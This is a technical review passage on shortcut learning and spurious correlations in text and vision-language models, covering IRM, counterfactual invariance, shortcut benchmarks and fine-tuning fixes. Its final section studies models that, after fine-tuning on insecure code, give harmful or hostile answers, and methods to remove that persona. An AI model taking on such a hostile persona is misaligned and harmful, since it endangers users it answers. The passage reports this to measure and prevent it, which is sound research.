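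| Professions | ERM, OOD | IRM, OOD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney and paralegal | 8.4 | 47.1 | 38.8 |
| Professor and psychologist | 22.5 | 79.6 | 57.1 |
| Chiropractor and psychologist | 33.9 | 77.4 | 43.5 |
| Chiropractor and nurse | 41.9 | 73.6 | 31.7 |
| Physician and nurse | 35.0 | 83.6 | 48.6 |
| DJ and nurse | 47.1 | 91.7 | 44.6 |
| Rapper and psychologist | 39.8 | 79.4 | 39.6 |
| DJ and paralegal | 74.9 | 81.5 | 6.6 |
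| Rapper and paralegal | 77.3 | 86.9 | 9.6 |
| Rapper and nurse | 52.7 | 87.0 | 34.3 |

Mean accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. The researchers flipped 25% of the training labels but kept the original test labels. If the test labels had the same noise, even a perfect classifier could expect at most 75% accuracy, and eight of IRM's ten scores are higher than that. The highest possible accuracy is therefore close to 100%, and IRM still made many errors. Its accuracy for attorneys and paralegals rose by almost 39 points but remained slightly below chance.

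Label noise probably did not have the same effect as in Colored MNIST. Grunenwald and colleagues describe linking gender to the *original* profession and then flipping labels. In that order, gender matches the noisy training label in only 74.5% and 65% of cases, while the true profession matches it in 75%. A classifier that recognized the profession perfectly would therefore gain nothing from gender. ERM more likely failed because gender was easier than profession to extract from the frozen text vectors, especially with noisy labels and environments with as few as 1,000 examples.

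The first five pairs in the table are close together in the language model's representation, and the last five are far apart. IRM gained an average of 43.9 points for the close pairs and 26.9 for the distant ones. This makes sense, because a model is more likely to rely on gender when the professions themselves are hard to distinguish. But the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 9 if the pairs are treated as independent. They are not independent, because all ten include a nurse, a psychologist or a paralegal. The two smallest gains are for pairs in which ERM already scored about 75% or more, and the gain for DJs and paralegals has a standard deviation of 13 points over three runs.

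A supplementary test with six professions also suggests that gender matters less when other cues are strong. ERM scored 70.6% when the correlation was reversed, compared with 16.7% for guessing, although this was a single run.

These biographies still contained names and pronouns, so the classifier did not have to infer gender from subtle cues. The correlation does occur naturally in the text, unlike one created by inserting a word. The experiment therefore shows that IRM can reduce reliance on gender when explicit markers are available, but it provides little evidence about the proxies that remain without them. Repeating it on biographies with names and pronouns removed would test whether IRM also reduces reliance on those proxies. The edited text would also provide a useful baseline, since deleting the markers may achieve much of the same improvement without environments or a penalty.

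### When the same words mean different things

Invariance may be the wrong goal if a word's meaning differs between communities. A remark about an ethnic group may be hostile in one forum and friendly in a forum run by members of that group. An invariant classifier would have to ignore such remarks, even if they are informative within each forum.

In *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021) propose dividing the environments into sets of similar ones and applying IRM separately within each set. In their example, an outcome $Y$ depends on $X_1$ in the same way everywhere and on $X_2$ in a way that varies by community. A third feature, $X_3$, is an effect of $Y$ and serves as the shortcut. IRM can use only $X_1$ when applied to all the environments together, but within each community it can also use $X_2$ and still reject $X_3$, provided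 that the community's environments differ enough to reveal the shortcut.

The experiments use simulated data with 24 environments. When the environments overlapped heavily, dividing them into more sets lowered the average error but made errors less equal across environments. When the environments overlapped little and the classes were well separated, using more sets could both lower the average error and make errors more equal. Fairness here means similar errors in every environment, so the results do not show whether a classifier would treat demographic groups equally within an environment.

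Toxicity detection is only a proposed application. Choraria and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide real environments or how to choose a classifier for a new text. A bad division could also let classifiers rely on the shortcut again. If each of the two training environments in the Civil Comments experiment were its own set, IRM would have nothing to compare, and a mention of the group would again predict toxicity with 80% or 90% accuracy. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between communities are legitimate. If a forum's members routinely insult a minority, a classifier trained for that forum alone could learn to treat any mention of the minority as toxic.

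## How image shortcuts and textual proxies differ

The toxic-comment experiment used the same correlation strengths as Colored MNIST, but IRM's lead over ERM fell from about 50 points to at most 10. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* suggests that one reason is that the group a comment discusses is harder to infer than a digit's colour. ERM therefore has a weaker shortcut to exploit, so IRM has less error to correct.

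This is a difference in how directly the input shows the feature, and it does not match the divide between images and text:

| | Direct: one marker shows the feature | Indirect: many cues together suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Digit colour in Colored MNIST; coloured patches beside skin lesions | Gender in CelebA; the hospital that took a chest X-ray |
| Text | Final punctuation in PunctuatedSST-2; an inserted "moon" or "sun" | Gender in biographies without names and pronouns; dialect in tweets |

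Gender in CelebA is a sensitive attribute that a network has to infer from the whole photograph, while an exclamation mark at the end of a film review is as easy to detect as the color of a red digit. The distinction between explicit cues and inferred attributes is also not sharp. A Waterbirds background covers thousands of pixels, but a designer can replace it in one step. A biography that contains "she" states gender explicitly, but if someone deletes the pronouns, a model has to infer gender from the rest of the text.

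### How well a model can read the feature

The classifier that Cheng and colleagues used to score biographies for femininity could tell women's from men's with 68% accuracy, without explicit gender markers. Suppose a designer put an attribute this hard to read in the place of colour in Colored MNIST, so that it matched the label 85% of the time on average in training and 10% of the time at test. If the mistakes in reading it are unrelated to the label, a rule that uses only the inferred attribute is right in

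$$0.68 \times 0.85 + 0.32 \times 0.15 = 62.6\%$$

of training cases and 35.6% of test cases, compared with 85% and 10% for colour.

The core feature in Colored MNIST matches the label 75% of the time, so it would now be a better cue than the inferred attribute, even for ERM. Accuracy might hardly fall when the correlation reversed, even if the model still used the attribute to adjust its predicted probabilities. The inferred attribute would match the label 60.8% of the time in one training environment and 64.4% in the other. That gap of 3.6 points, instead of 10, would give IRM much less to detect.

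Before building such a test, a designer should train a classifier to predict the attribute from the same inputs and use its accuracy in this calculation. The result is a lower bound, because a larger or fully fine-tuned model may predict the attribute more accurately.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two ways to test a text classifier with edited inputs. An *invariance test* changes something causally unrelated to the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that should flip the label and checks that the prediction flips. Recolouring a digit is an ideal invariance test because it changes only the colour.

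Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what such a test is trying to establish. Let $Z$ be a property that should not affect the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the input that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

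For an indirect feature, nobody can produce $X(z')$ reliably. If the subject of a biography had been a man, the author might have mentioned a different college and different hobbies and awards, but swapping the pronouns changes none of these. Veitch and colleagues had the same difficulty with sentiment in Amazon reviews. They swapped positive and negative adjectives from two word lists, which they say gives only a limited set of counterfactual pairs. A model that passes such a test could still respond to sentiment expressed in other words.

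### Why the right constraint depends on what causes what

Veitch and colleagues therefore ask what a counterfactually invariant predictor must look like in ordinary data, where each example has a recorded value of $Z$. The answer depends on the causal direction:

- **The label shapes the text.** A reviewer's star rating influences what the review says. An invariant predictor then satisfies $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$: among examples with the same label, its predictions have the same distribution for every value of $Z$. This is equalized odds.
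- **The text shapes the label, and a hidden common cause links $Y$ and $Z$.** Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, and the type of product may influence both its tone and their votes. The condition is then $f(X) \perp Z$, which is demographic parity.
- **The text shapes the label, and selection of the examples links $Y$ and $Z$.** The condition is equalized odds again, but only if the link is *purely spurious*. This means that once $Z$ is known, the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence contains everything relevant to $Y$.

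Colored MNIST shows how a penalty based on a mismatched condition can count against the classifier the benchmark is meant to favour. Colour depends only on the final label, so among images with the same label it is unrelated to the digit's shape. A classifier that identifies shape perfectly and ignores colour therefore has an equalized odds distance of 0. But 85% of red digits in the pooled training data have label 1, so this classifier predicts 1 for 67.5% of red digits and 32.5% of green ones. Its demographic parity distance is 35 points, which a demographic parity penalty would push it to reduce.

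The conflict is general. If a classifier has the same true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $u$ in both groups, its demographic parity distance is

$$|t - u| \times |P(Y=1 \mid Z=1) - P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)|.$$

It can meet both conditions only if the label is unrelated to $Z$ or its predictions are unrelated to the label.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT with a penalty for violating either demographic parity or equalized odds. In one experiment, the model had to predict review scores, and $Z$ was encoded by replacing common words such as "the" with marked versions such as "thexxxxx". In this setup, the label affects the text. With the equalized-odds penalty, changing the marks flipped only 1.4% of predictions. With the demographic-parity penalty, the lowest share flipped was 2.8%, and accuracy was lower.

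The researchers then used sentiment as $Z$ in unaltered reviews. For models predicting whether a product was tagged as clothing, a label that again shapes the text, the mismatched penalty increased sensitivity to swapped adjectives. For models predicting helpfulness, the demographic-parity penalty gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed. This result is somewhat artificial, because the researchers created the correlation by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews. In MultiNLI, a more natural case, annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, and only the equalized-odds penalty improved worst-group accuracy.

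These penalties need a record of the shortcut $Z$ but only one training environment, whereas IRM needs several environments but no record of $Z$. Meeting the condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, because the condition applies to whole distributions, not individual texts. The threshold adjustment in the study by Cheng and colleagues is a cautionary example.

For biographies, the occupation shapes the text, so equalized odds is the natural score. Toxic comments are harder to classify. Readers label the comments after reading them, and the researchers created the reversed correlation by selecting comments, which would also favour equalized odds if the correlation were purely spurious. But if annotators react to the mere mention of a group, the correlation is not purely spurious, and none of the three cases applies. Eisenstein (2022) adds in *Informativeness and Invariance*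 that the causal direction is often debatable, because a writer may have had the label in mind while an annotator inferred it from the text. Anyone who reports one of these fairness scores should therefore say which direction they assumed.

### Errors in the labels and in the attribute

In Colored MNIST, label errors are equally common for red and green digits. But in toxicity datasets, annotators mislabel comments about some groups more often than comments about others, and *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* warns that this may make toxicity itself look like an unstable feature.

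In the dialect example, the invented label error rates were 5% for most harmless comments and 25% for those that mention one group. If 10% of harmless comments in one environment mention the group, 7% of all harmless comments there have the wrong label. If 50% mention it in another environment, 15% do. Even a classifier that recognized toxicity perfectly would then agree with the recorded labels less often in the second environment. IRM tolerates only small differences in label error between environments, as Choe and colleagues found with Colored MNIST. A test with textual proxies therefore needs an estimate of the label error rate in each group, which requires relabelling a sample of comments.

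The attribute labels can also be wrong. When a program colours digits, the colour labels are exact, but in Civil Comments the group labels are annotators' scores from 0 to 1 for how much a comment concerns a group. The researchers treated any score above 0 as positive because positive labels were scarce, and they left out comments about more than one of their four identities.

Such a low threshold can produce many false positives when the group is rare. Suppose 5% of comments concern a group, and the annotation catches 90% of these but also marks 2% of all other comments. Only 70% of the marked comments concern the group. If a classifier's true error rates differ by 20 points between comments about the group and other comments, the measured difference is about 14 points, assuming the annotation mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors. A method could therefore appear fairer simply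 because the group labels are worse.

Wang and Culotta had two annotators label words as spurious or genuine. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words and disagreed mostly over slang and abbreviations, but deciding which group a whole comment concerns may well be harder. Wang and Culotta also called a sentence toxic if its score was at least 0.7 and non-toxic if it was at most 0.5. Leaving out the sentences in between makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real moderation.

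### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Colour has no bearing on which digit an image shows, so an ideal classifier ignores it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that many so-called spurious features in language are different, because even a person needs them to find the right label. They describe a feature $x_i$ of a text with label $y$ by two probabilities, averaged over the contexts in which the feature could occur:

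- The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, in examples that have both $x_i$ and $y$.
- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce label $y$, in examples that have neither.

The name "Spielberg" in a film review has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS). The word "not" in natural language inference has a high PN, since removing it often changes whether two sentences contradict each other, but a low PS, since adding it does not reliably create a contradiction.

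Joshi, Pan and He compared an irrelevant feature with a necessary one in MultiNLI. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of 25% of the hypotheses; 90% of those hypotheses were labeled "neutral". The necessary feature was word overlap between the two sentences. They first balanced the data so that neither feature predicted the label, then repeatedly projected the model's representation to remove the information that a linear classifier could use to detect the feature. Removing information about the punctuation hardly affected accuracy on the task, but removing information about word overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the group they examined, sentence pairs with high overlap but no entailment.

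Balancing the data also worked differently for the two features. Models trained on balanced data with "!!" did about as well on data without it, and vice versa. Models trained only on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. This is probably because the two kinds of pairs require different knowledge, such as synonyms in one and facts about the world in the other. A gap between groups is therefore weak evidence that a model misuses a necessary feature.

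A low score on a challenge set can also have causes other than the shortcut being tested. RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, scored 93.6% on MultiNLI sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, but 56.2% on such pairs from HANS, a set built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS also uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, including certain passives, so unfamiliar grammar may partly explain the low score.

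A mention of a demographic group can be irrelevant to whether one comment is toxic but necessary for judging another. Calling a religious group vermin is toxic, while calling rats vermin is not. A classifier that ignored what was being called vermin could not tell the two apart, so complete invariance to group mentions is probably the wrong target for toxicity detection.

In occupation classification, the line between proxies and relevant words is easier to draw but still uncertain. Cheng and colleagues counted a word as relevant to an occupation if it was significantly more common in that occupation among both women's and men's biographies. For a typical occupation, about 40% of words failed this test. A classifier that saw only those words identified gender with 61% accuracy on average, so some of the information about gender has no obvious use in predicting occupation. However, the test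 is deliberately cautious and may count some proxies as relevant.

### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for a stricter view that needs no list of relevant words: in a test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label at all. "Amazing" may be common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. With two classes, their condition is $P(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$.

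They show why real datasets break this condition. Suppose the people who collect the data start from a balanced source but reject a negative example containing "amazing" with probability $r$, drawing another example instead. The share of positive labels among examples with that word becomes $1/(2-r)$. To detect the imbalance in $n$ occurrences with a positive share of $\hat p$, they use the statistic

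$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}.$$

With $r = 0.1$, the expected share is 52.6%, which gives $z \approx 0.5$ for 100 occurrences and $z \approx 5.3$ for 10,000. Testing 28,000 words at the 1% level, corrected for multiple tests, requires a $z$ of about 5, so the same slight bias becomes detectable only because the dataset is larger.

Weak correlations of this kind can affect models. On SNLI, Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model inputs containing a single word. The average probability the model assigned to the class associated with the word was 8 to 15 points higher for words with large $z$ values than for words with small ones. On RTE, another inference dataset, the difference was only 2 points.

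Eisenstein replies that a feature can correlate with the label without affecting it. In his toy example of a classic spurious correlation, restaurant reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. If 80% of sentences about pizza are positive, the word "pizza" predicts the label, but changing it to "sushi" does not alter whether the sentence is positive.

A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose half of the positive sentences use "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones use "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". No single word predicts the label, yet changing either word in the phrase flips it. Eisenstein concludes that individual words will nearly always correlate with the label, and that only knowledge of the task can show which correlations are a threat. He recommends focusing on words that predict the label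 even though changing them would not affect it.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants accurate sentiment predictions, but their condition is meant for testing whether a machine understands language. Eisenstein's criterion is more useful for proxies. In a set of surgeons' and nurses' biographies, a statistical test could flag both "surgery" and "women's college", and only someone who knows what surgeons do can tell which one belongs in the prediction. The test is still a good way to find candidate proxies, although it would miss one made up of a combination of words.

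### A grey digit and a biography without "she"

Converting the red and green versions of a digit image to grayscale makes them the same input. Every classifier, however it was trained, then gives them the same prediction, so it is counterfactually invariant to colour.

Now take a biography that says "She graduated from a women's college", and delete "She". Suppose a classifier has to tell surgeons from nurses, and that women wrote or are the subject of 15% of the surgeons' biographies and 90% of the nurses'. In both occupations, 2% of the women's biographies mention a women's college, and none of the men's do. The phrase then multiplies the odds in favour of "nurse" by

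$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.15 \times 0.02} = 6.$$

The pronoun "she" had the same effect, since $0.90/0.15$ is also 6. While the pronoun was there, the phrase added no information, because the reader already knew the person's gender. Once the pronoun is deleted, the phrase has its full effect. If the rest of a surgeon's biography implies an 80% chance of "surgeon", the phrase lowers that to 40%, and the prediction becomes "nurse".

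If a classifier relied on the phrase "a women's college" after pronouns had been removed, a test that swaps pronouns would not detect the problem. Measuring accuracy by gender would hardly reveal it either, because even if the classifier got every female surgeon with this phrase wrong, the true positive rate for women would fall by only 2 points. Changing "a women's college" to "a college" would expose the effect, but only if the tester had thought of that phrase. Deleting everything that correlates with gender would also remove legitimate evidence, such as a surgical specialty that is more common among women.

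### What carries over from images

The main design rules cover how far the correlation must shift, how much the training environments must differ, and how to select models. They apply to textual proxies as well as image shortcuts because they follow from how the methods work, whatever the input.

Results for particular methods carry over much less well, and failures probably carry over better than successes. A method that cannot suppress a digit's colour, even when the environments differ clearly, is unlikely to suppress dozens of faint cues. But success with colour is only weak evidence that a method can suppress those cues. Grunenwald and colleagues similarly describe their own inserted words as controlled stand-ins for more diffuse shortcuts in real text. A penalty weight tuned on colour is also unlikely to suit a proxy, because the environments look more alike when the feature is harder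 to read.

The grayscale baseline has no exact counterpart for biographies either. The closest substitute is a training set of the same size in which gender does not predict occupation, though a model trained on it may still be less accurate for some occupations or groups than for others.

Out-of-distribution accuracy is enough to measure success on Colored MNIST, where the right answer never depends on colour. Evaluations of a textual proxy should also report error rates for each group, measured with checked labels, and the results of editing specific phrases.

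Testing whether the attribute is still detectable inside the trained model is a poor substitute for these measures. After Joshi, Pan and He balanced their training data, a linear classifier could still detect word overlap from the model's representation with 91.5% accuracy, up from 90.5%. It could also still detect "!!" with 97.7% accuracy, although by a second measure this information had become much harder to extract. A model can retain information about gender without using it to choose an occupation, so evidence that it relies on gender has to come from its predictions.

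## Testing large pretrained models

The tests described so far use training data that the tester chose or could at least inspect. A large pretrained model has learned from a vast collection of web text and images that outsiders usually cannot see, so they cannot set the strength of a correlation in it, divide it into environments or count its groups. They can examine only the model's answers, and a wrong answer may come from a shortcut or from a lack of skill.

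### Waterbirds and CelebA without training

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on the Waterbirds images without training them on that dataset. The prompt listed the species that count as waterbirds. The first four columns give accuracy in percent, and the last two, in percentage points, are calculated from them.

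| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Effect of bird | Effect of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6 | 81.4 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 68 | 23 |
| Llama-3.2 | 94.3 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 70.9 | 42 | 23 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 59.3 | 13.2 | 77.4 | 99.8 | 25 | 34 |

The effect of the background is how much more often a model answers "waterbird" over water than over land for the same kind of bird. The effect of the bird is how much more often it answers "waterbird" for waterbirds than for landbirds on the same background. Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 depend on the background equally, but their worst-group accuracies are 64.0% and 39.0%. Llama-3.2 scores lower because it is worse at telling the birds apart, so a reader who saw only worst-group accuracy would wrongly conclude that it relies more on the background.

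Hosseini and colleagues warn that the pasted pictures may confuse these models. Such confusion should mostly reduce the effect of the bird, because the birds on matching backgrounds are pasted too.

CelebA is now less useful as a benchmark. Qwen2-VL recognized blond hair on 96.6% of blond men, the group on which ordinary classifiers had failed. Its lowest accuracy for any group was 74.8%, on women who are not blond, but many of the disputed photographs are ambiguous even to people.

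### How SpuriVerse finds shortcuts

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's errors instead of a shortcut chosen in advance. They built the SpuriVerse benchmark in five steps:

1. Run GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, taken from four existing benchmarks, and collect its 11,225 errors.
2. Ask GPT-4o which errors a spurious correlation could explain and which feature was responsible. This left 1,717 errors, and human annotators accepted 194 of them.
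3. Write two scene descriptions for each question, one with the suspected feature and one without it. The correct answer is the same for both.
4. Generate ten images from each description with Stable Diffusion, and have people check them.
5. Keep the question if accuracy is at least 30 points higher without the feature than with it, for at least one of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max.

For example, a model may answer that it is raining because a person is holding an umbrella, even though the day is sunny. The generated pairs show sunny scenes with and without an umbrella.

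The final benchmark has 124 shortcuts, each with its original image and the ten generated images that contain the misleading feature, for a total of 1,364 questions.

The last step is a control that distinguishes a shortcut from a lack of skill. A model that cannot judge the weather should do badly on both sets of images, while one misled by the umbrella should do badly only on the images that show it. But with only ten images per set, a model whose true accuracy was 70% on both would show a gap of 30 points or more by chance about 11% of the time. With three such models and independent errors, the chance that at least one shows such a gap is about 30%. Some of the 124 shortcuts may therefore be false alarms, which a second batch of generated images could identify.

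The categories are also questionable. One of them, visual resemblance, includes mistaking a mannequin for a real person, which is arguably an ordinary recognition error.

### Scores below guessing

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of them.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Random questions from the same benchmarks |
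|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

Guessing would score 40.7% on average. The best score on the original images was 37.9%, which is consistent with guessing because the standard error with 124 questions is about 4 points. Most of the other scores are clearly below 40.7%, so something other than a lack of skill must have drawn those models to particular wrong answers.

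The questions are ones that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. Other models may share its errors for many reasons besides a shortcut, including wrong answers in the source benchmarks. GPT-4o's own accuracy of 15.3% is mostly a result of this selection. Random questions are also a weak comparison, because they differ from the selected ones in many ways besides the misleading feature. A fairer test would compare accuracy on newly generated images with and without the feature, for models that weren't used to select the questions.

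All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show how current models would do.

Changing the prompt helped somewhat. When Yang and colleagues warned the models about misleading features and asked them to describe them before answering, GPT-4o's score on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 37.9% to 51.6%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the warning helped less.

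### Does fine-tuning help with unseen shortcuts?

Yang and colleagues then split the data by shortcut, fine-tuned two models on some of the shortcuts, and tested them on others that were absent from training. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.2-11B, then Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over five splits.

| Fine-tuning data | Original images, unseen shortcuts | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 / 35.2 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
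| Random questions | 48.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 79.8 |
| Original images | 59.2 / 45.6 | 66.5 / 81.4 |
| Generated images with the feature | 80.0 / 78.4 | 56.8 / 67.2 |
| Generated images and random questions | 71.2 / 64.8 | 64.7 / 74.5 |

Fine-tuning on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen shortcuts but lowered accuracy on random questions by 14 to 17 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, overall accuracy would rise only if more than about a quarter of all questions contained a misleading feature. Yang and colleagues confirmed such a feature in 0.2% of the questions they started with. The true share is probably higher, because they checked only the questions GPT-4o got wrong, but it seems unlikely to reach a quarter in ordinary use.

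They suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. But the models may instead have learned to reject whatever answer looks obvious, since the most obvious cue in every one of these training images points to a wrong answer. That would be a new shortcut, and it would also explain the losses on random questions. Testing the models on images where the obvious cue is right, such as an umbrella in the rain, would distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy fell on those images, the models would have learned to distrust obvious cues rather than to attend to the whole scene.

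### Crossing the object with the cue

SpurLens looks for shortcuts without starting from a model's errors. GPT-4 proposes cues that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant, and an object detector ranks real photographs by how clearly each cue is visible. The model being tested then has to detect whether the object is present in images with and without the object, and with and without the cue.

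Hosseini and colleagues tested five models, including Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from February 2026. On everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, it recognized objects in 96.9% of images with the strongest cue and 86.4% of those without it. When the object was absent, the model wrongly reported it in 6.8% of images with the cue and 0.3% of those without. On a set of ImageNet classes, the rate of these false reports rose from 1.9% without the cue to 18.8% with it.

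The images without the object are better evidence of a shortcut than the images that show it in an unusual setting. An object in an unusual setting may also be smaller or partly hidden, which would lower accuracy even for a model that ignored the setting. If a model reports a nonexistent hydrant in an image of a street but not in an image of a kitchen, difficulty recognizing objects is a less natural explanation.

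The sizes of the gaps are less reliable, because Hosseini and colleagues report only the cue with the largest gap for each object. Suppose 20 cues have no effect and accuracy is 90%. With 50 images at each end of the ranking, each gap has a standard error of 6 points, and the largest of 20 independent gaps would average about 11 points. They compared their results with a random baseline and found them statistically significant. Choosing the cue on half of the images and measuring its gap on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

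Completely black images are another useful control. In the COCO experiment, Qwen2-VL reported the object in 5.5% of them, so some of its false reports come from a tendency to answer yes.

Other recent benchmarks use similar controls:

- *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares answers to the real image with answers to a blank image, a scrambled one, no image at all and a similar image with a different correct answer. A model that does equally well without the image must be using the question.
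- *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs original and altered images in five domains.
- *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) uses generated pictures of counterintuitive scenes. These need a matched set of ordinary generated scenes, since a model may simply be bad at unfamiliar pictures.

Tools for finding candidate shortcuts have improved too. *SPELUNKA* (2026) recovered the background features of Waterbirds without bird or background labels. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose shortcuts as rules that a program can check, then tests them with edited texts.

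### Removing a visual shortcut

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents PURGE, a method that trains a model to keep its answers on images of an object but stop answering "yes" on images that show only the object's usual surroundings. On the paper's own test set, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

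The researchers also tested images from which they had removed the object. The model reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of these images before the treatment and in 12% to 23% afterwards. A model that always answered "no" would score 0% here, so the result needs to be checked against images that do contain the object. On a standard set of questions about which objects are present, LLaVA-1.6-7B found 54.5% of the objects before the treatment and 96.2% after the most effective version of it, so it had not merely learned to say "no".

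The model may still have learned to output "no" for edited images, because some versions of the method train on images with the object masked out. A good control would mask or repaint another part of the image and leave the object visible.

The paper also reports that, of the answers to 2,400 questions in MM-SpuBench, a benchmark for vision-language shortcuts, 464 changed from wrong to right after treatment and 18 from right to wrong. These counts imply 78.3% accuracy after treatment, but another part of the paper gives 71.9% for what seems to be the same model. MM-SpuBench tests reliance on shortcuts only indirectly, because its questions are about which feature best identifies an object. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could name a spurious feature and still recognize the object by the right one.

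### Planting a shortcut during fine-tuning

Testers regain control when they fine-tune a pretrained model themselves, because they choose the fine-tuning data. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In their training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had a score of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this correlation.

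As in the many-to-many half of Spawrious, the training data do not show whether a model should use the shortcut. Inoculation prompting supplies the missing information in an unexpected way. During training, an added instruction tells the model that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. At test time, the instruction is absent. The idea is that a model has less to learn from the shortcut if the prompt already accounts for it. Wichers and colleagues sketch this as

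$$\text{change in reliance} = k\,(T^* - T_s),$$

where $T^*$ is the reliance that the training data reward, $T_s$ is the reliance that the instruction produces before training, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose that a model starts at 10 on a scale of 100, the data reward 90, and $k = 1$. Ordinary training raises its reliance to 90. If the instruction alone already produces 80, training adds only 10, and the model ends at 20 without the instruction.

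The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Wichers and colleagues ran several controls that make this result convincing:

- A model trained on data without the correlation shows what accuracy is achievable.
- Instructions about food or shoe size worked much worse, so the benefit does not come from merely changing the prompt between training and testing.
- Using the instruction on data without the shortcut did no significant harm.

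They also measured reliance on the shortcut as accuracy on data where the shortcut holds minus accuracy on data where it is reversed, which separates reliance from skill. A model that scores 80% on the first and 50% on the second uses the shortcut, while one that scores 50% on both is probably weak at the task. Across instructions, reliance before training had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after training, so a developer can compare instructions before training.

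The method requires knowing the shortcut in advance. The treated model also relied on ambiance *more* when a test prompt told it to. A single result of this kind may not generalize. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on several tasks with planted shortcuts and found that none was consistently best.

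### Removing an unwanted trait

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the internal directions that represent an unwanted concept while the model trains. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare it with their own method, GRASP, which needs no label for the concept. GRASP has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual.
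2. Find the strongest direction in each weight update, described by unit vectors $u$ and $v$.
3. Start again from the original model, and remove that direction from every gradient $g$ by replacing it with $g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$.

The method assumes that the unwanted trait dominates the update, while the task is varied enough to spread over many directions.

The main test by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues uses a known side effect. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Here the trait is a malicious persona that accompanies the code in the training data. As a control, they cite an earlier experiment in which the side effect did not occur when the same insecure code appeared in an educational setting, which shows that learning to write insecure code is not enough to cause it.

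| Method | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded (%) | Success at the coding task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, first version | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, second version | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| GRASP | 0.0 | 92.3 |

The concept ablation figures come from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues. The test has 800 answers, so the difference between 0.5% and 0.0% is about four answers. GRASP's advantage on the coding task is clearer, but it had three passes through the data. With two passes, it scored 86.2%.

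Including incoherent answers raises the misalignment rate for ordinary fine-tuning from 4.0% to 59.1%, so most of the apparent misalignment under that measure may reflect damage to the model's general ability to answer.

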